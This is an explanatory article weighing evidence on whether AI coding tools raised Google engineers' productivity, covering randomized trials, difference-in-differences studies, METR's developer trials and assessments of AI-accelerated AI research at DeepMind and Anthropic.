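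That article appeared on 21 October 2026 and still used the figure from April. Pichai declined to replace it in an interview with the *Big Technology Podcast* around the same time. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the host asked him to update the old 25%, and he answered that Google now tracks other measures. He cited a one-third fall in rollbacks (reversals of changes that engineers have already submitted) in the four weeks since Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model. Fraga (2026) put his dismissal of the percentage in the headline of *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*. Pichai called the number "meaningless" because "every part of code we now touch is influenced by AI deeply".

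## Whether Google's engineers became more productive

The 6% result of 2022 covered only the time between builds and tests. Google's later studies measured finished work, by how long a task took or how many changelists engineers submitted. Their headline gains range from 2% to 21%, but the studies measure different things, and some isolate the effect of AI much better than others.

### A build-repair tool tested on every developer

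A build turns source code into a program that can run, and it fails if the code contains certain errors. *Safely repairing broken builds with ML* (Johnston and Tang, 2024) describes a model that suggests repairs. Google keeps a snapshot of the code each time an engineer saves a file, along with the log of every build. The team used these records to find what engineers had changed between a build breaking and working again, and trained the model on those changes. An engineer whose build fails can preview the suggested repair, then accept or reject it.

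Google gave the tool to a random half of all its developers and compared them with the other half for 11 weeks. Developers with the tool spent about 2% less active coding time on each changelist, and about 2% less time on it after sending it for review. They also submitted about 2% more changelists per week. The three results are consistent, because engineers who spend the same total time on changelists but 2% less on each one will finish about 2% more.

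Johnston and Tang's results are the best evidence Google has published that an AI tool increased output, because assignment was random and covered the whole workforce. They call the gains statistically significant but give no confidence intervals, and they do not report whether changelists stayed the same size.

The 2% is also an average over everyone who had access, including people who never used the tool. Johnston and Tang later observed that about 34% of users with a broken build in a given month applied a suggested repair. If a third of the people with access had used the tool during the test and nobody else benefited, the gain among users would have been about 6%.

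Faster work could have meant worse code, so the team also counted rollbacks and failures in automatic checks for faults such as memory corruption. They detected no difference between changelists with an AI repair and those without. That comparison is weaker than the main one, because engineers chose which repairs to accept and presumably rejected those that looked risky.

### Ninety-six engineers on one task

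In June and July 2024, Google ran a smaller trial that found a much larger effect, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024). The researchers timed 96 engineers who were proficient in C++ and had been at Google for at least a year. A random half used three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to the code around it, and one that writes or edits code from a plain-language request. The others turned all three off.

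Engineers started with a changelist of ten files and 474 lines, which they had to extend so that a fictional product recorded messages in Google's internal storage. This meant navigating unfamiliar code, changing several kinds of file and getting all the tests to pass.

Ninety-three people finished the task. Those with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes averaged by those without it. The published estimate of 21% comes from a regression, which adjusts for differences between the two groups. It also uses the logarithm of each time, so that a few very slow engineers do not dominate the result.

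The adjustment changed the estimated effect of AI, which was 26% in an analysis that left out engineers' coding hours and seniority. By chance, 44% of the AI group usually coded for five or more hours a day, compared with 28% of the control group, and engineers who coded that much took about 32% less time than others with similar characteristics.

The 95% confidence interval for the 21% estimate runs from 40% less time to 3% more. A simple comparison of the two groups was significant at the 95% level, but the adjusted estimate was not. A benefit on this task is therefore likely, but the trial doesn't establish its size.

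The control group may also have been at an artificial disadvantage. All three features were already available to engineers across Google, so those in the control group who relied on them had to work in a way they weren't used to. The measured time also covered only coding and closely related activity, not the review that a real changelist goes through.

Paradis and colleagues warn that the effect may not apply more broadly, and that a result for Google's tools in the summer of 2024 may not hold for other tools or later dates.

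### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

The largest increase in changelists comes from a study of Transform Code, a Google tool that edits the code an engineer selects, following a typed instruction such as "add tests". Tabachnyk and colleagues compared about 36,000 developers who started using it during 2024 with about 18,000 who had not by December. They found that adopters submitted 17.5% more changelists per month than they would have without it (95% confidence interval 15.9% to 19.0%).

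Nobody assigned these engineers to use the tool, so the study compares how output changed among adopters and non-adopters, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose engineers who adopt the tool in May go from 10 changelists a month to 13, while non-adopters go from 8 to 9. Because non-adopters gained one changelist, the method assumes that adopters would have reached 11 without the tool. It attributes the other two changelists to the tool, a gain of 18%.

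The subtraction removes fixed differences between the groups. If adopters were always more productive, that difference was also present before May and is subtracted out. Tabachnyk and colleagues also adjusted for factors such as role, seniority and programming language, and found that the two groups had followed similar trends in the months before adoption.

The method cannot control for anything else that changes when an engineer adopts the tool. An engineer who finishes a month of planning and starts to write code will submit more changelists and have more reason to try a coding tool. Tabachnyk and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The effect was largest in the first two months, and they suggest the tool's novelty may be the reason. A burst of coding that led engineers to adopt the tool would produce the same pattern.

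After accounting for changelist size, the study found no significant change in active coding time per changelist. If changelists stayed the same size and each took as long as before, engineers submitted 17.5% more of them by spending 17.5% more time coding, not by coding faster.

Some of the extra time may have come from shorter searches, since the periods when engineers left the editor to look for information became 3.6% shorter. But unless engineers also searched less often, this could account for all the extra time only if they spent nearly five times as long searching as coding.

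Another possibility is that engineers split the same work into smaller changelists. Tabachnyk and colleagues tested versions of both explanations. They reported roughly similar gains when they reanalysed the data by changelist size and when they left out people whose coding time had changed a lot, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole effect.

Still, 17.5% looks high for how little people used the tool. Later figures show an average of 11 requests per user per week, each about 37 characters long. For someone who codes 20 hours a week, 17.5% more output equals three and a half hours of work, or about 19 minutes per request. It seems more likely that the tool produced a smaller gain and that part of the 17.5% came from when people chose to adopt it.

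### Ten per cent more capacity and a migration six times faster

In June 2025, Pichai estimated a 10% gain in what he called engineering velocity. This is the only one of these figures that covers the whole company and all its AI tools. Google measures the gain as extra hours of engineering capacity per week, so 10% would be four hours for an engineer who works 40.

The estimate compares the capacity Google has with the capacity it thinks it would have without AI. Pichai reported no control group or margin of error. Extra capacity also doesn't necessarily mean extra output, since an engineer might spend the four hours reviewing a colleague's AI-written code or in a meeting instead of building another feature.

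Google made its boldest claim in April 2026, when it reported completing a code migration six times faster than before. A migration moves software to a new library, format or system, usually without changing what it does for users. The claim compares the time one migration took with the time similar work used to take.

One migration is not representative of an engineer's average work. Migrations suit AI better than most tasks because they often involve many similar edits, and existing tests can show whether the software still works. A company is also likely to publicise its most impressive example. If migrations took up 5% of engineers' time, making every migration six times faster would save only about 4% of their total time.

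### The case for a general gain and the case against

Google's best argument is that studies with different weaknesses all found gains. Google assigned the build-repair tool at random, so self-selection cannot explain that result. Everyone in the 96-engineer trial had the same task, so its result cannot come from splitting work into smaller changelists. The Transform Code study covers a year of ordinary work, which a laboratory task cannot do.

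Paradis and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of three field experiments outside Google, with 4,867 developers, that also found a gain. Access to Copilot raised the number of pull requests, roughly what Google calls changelists, by 26%.

However, Google's studies are not fully independent evidence. They carry the same risk of publication bias as the 2022 result because Google was again evaluating its own tools. All three studies also predate the company's wide use of agents, so they cannot show how productivity changed as the reported AI share of code rose to 75% in April 2026.

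Doubters can point to Google employees who told the news site 404 Media that finishing a job takes as long as it did before. These accounts do not give an average, but they describe how code can appear sooner without the whole job getting faster, which a count of AI-written code would miss.

Stronger evidence for the doubters came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In a trial published in July 2025, it followed 16 experienced open-source developers through 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had made them faster, by 20%.

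The trial shows that AI can slow skilled developers down, at least on code they know thoroughly. It does not show that Google's engineers were slower, because the developers in the trial mostly used general-purpose tools from early 2025, while Google trains its tools on its own code and builds them into its own editor.

The developers in METR's study overestimated the benefit of AI, whereas the programmers in GitHub's Copilot trial underestimated it. If programmers can be wrong in either direction, neither enthusiastic surveys nor the complaints reported by 404 Media are a good guide to how much time AI saves.

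METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that the slowdown had probably not lasted. Developers who returned from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI (confidence interval 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits were an estimated 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower).

Both results are consistent with no effect, but the follow-up probably understated the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. The people and tasks that stood to gain most were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR concluded that the design no longer gave a reliable estimate.

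### Google DeepMind's assessment of its own research

Google has also considered whether AI is speeding up the development of AI itself. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October with a new model, assesses the risks from automating machine-learning research. The report finds that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some parts of the research are being automated but humans remain involved.

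"End-to-end" refers to the whole process of research and development, not just one stage such as writing code. Under this finding, AI could still give researchers a small overall speedup, or a large one in some stages that delays in others cancel out. The finding concerns AI research, so it does not show whether engineers working on Gmail or Maps finish more work.

Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI completed 91.3% of code changes at DeepMind as of September 2026. But only 11.9% of pull requests were almost fully autonomous, meaning a person gave instructions fewer than three times. Huxiu infers that the other 88.1% needed people to set the direction, make repeated corrections or rewrite important parts. The figures do not show how much work this took, which could range from three short instructions to a rewrite.

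Several weeks later, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more optimistic account in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November and summarised in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). He said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November.

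The two statements are hard to fully reconcile. The October report came out before three of the four releases, so the effect may have grown since. Releasing several versions of a model quickly is also easier than speeding up the research behind them. But an interview about successful products is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, and Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

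METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI had a much larger effect on research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment's main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

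Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result also doesn't carry over to Google, whose models and ways of working differ from Anthropic's. But it does make the modest gains in Google's 2024 studies a poor basis for assuming that AI's effect on research must still be small.

### Where the saved time can go

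A high AI share of code is compatible with a small gain in output because writing code is only one stage of the work. Suppose a feature used to take a team ten days, and AI now writes three-quarters of its code:

| Stage | Days before | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | 2 | 2 |
| Writing the code | 3 | 1 |
| Reviewing it | 2 | 3 |
| Testing and release | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |

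Writing the code has become three times faster, but the feature arrives only 10% sooner. Review takes an extra day here because the reviewers are reading code that nobody on the team wrote. If review took two extra days instead of one, the feature would arrive no sooner than before, and the AI share would still be 75%.

Google had good reasons to keep the later stages. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, written when the reported share was about a quarter, stresses that no AI-generated code reached users without human review. It also describes Google's heavy use of automated testing and of gradual releases, which reach a few users first to limit the damage from faults. Faster coding does not reduce the number of days a team spends watching such a release for problems.

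Deciding what to build can also limit output. A team that can write features five times as fast still has to work out which ones users want.

In AI research, the longest wait is often for experiments. Huxiu points out that training a large model takes months and depends on chips, power and buildings that are slow to expand. If researchers spend two weeks writing code for a training run that lasts three months, the project would be only about 13% shorter even if AI wrote the code instantly. AI could save much more time by helping researchers choose better experiments and run fewer of them, but the share of code written by AI would not measure that saving.

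Scientists in other fields report similar delays. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. The scientists put most of that time back into research, but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need for ways to check AI output.
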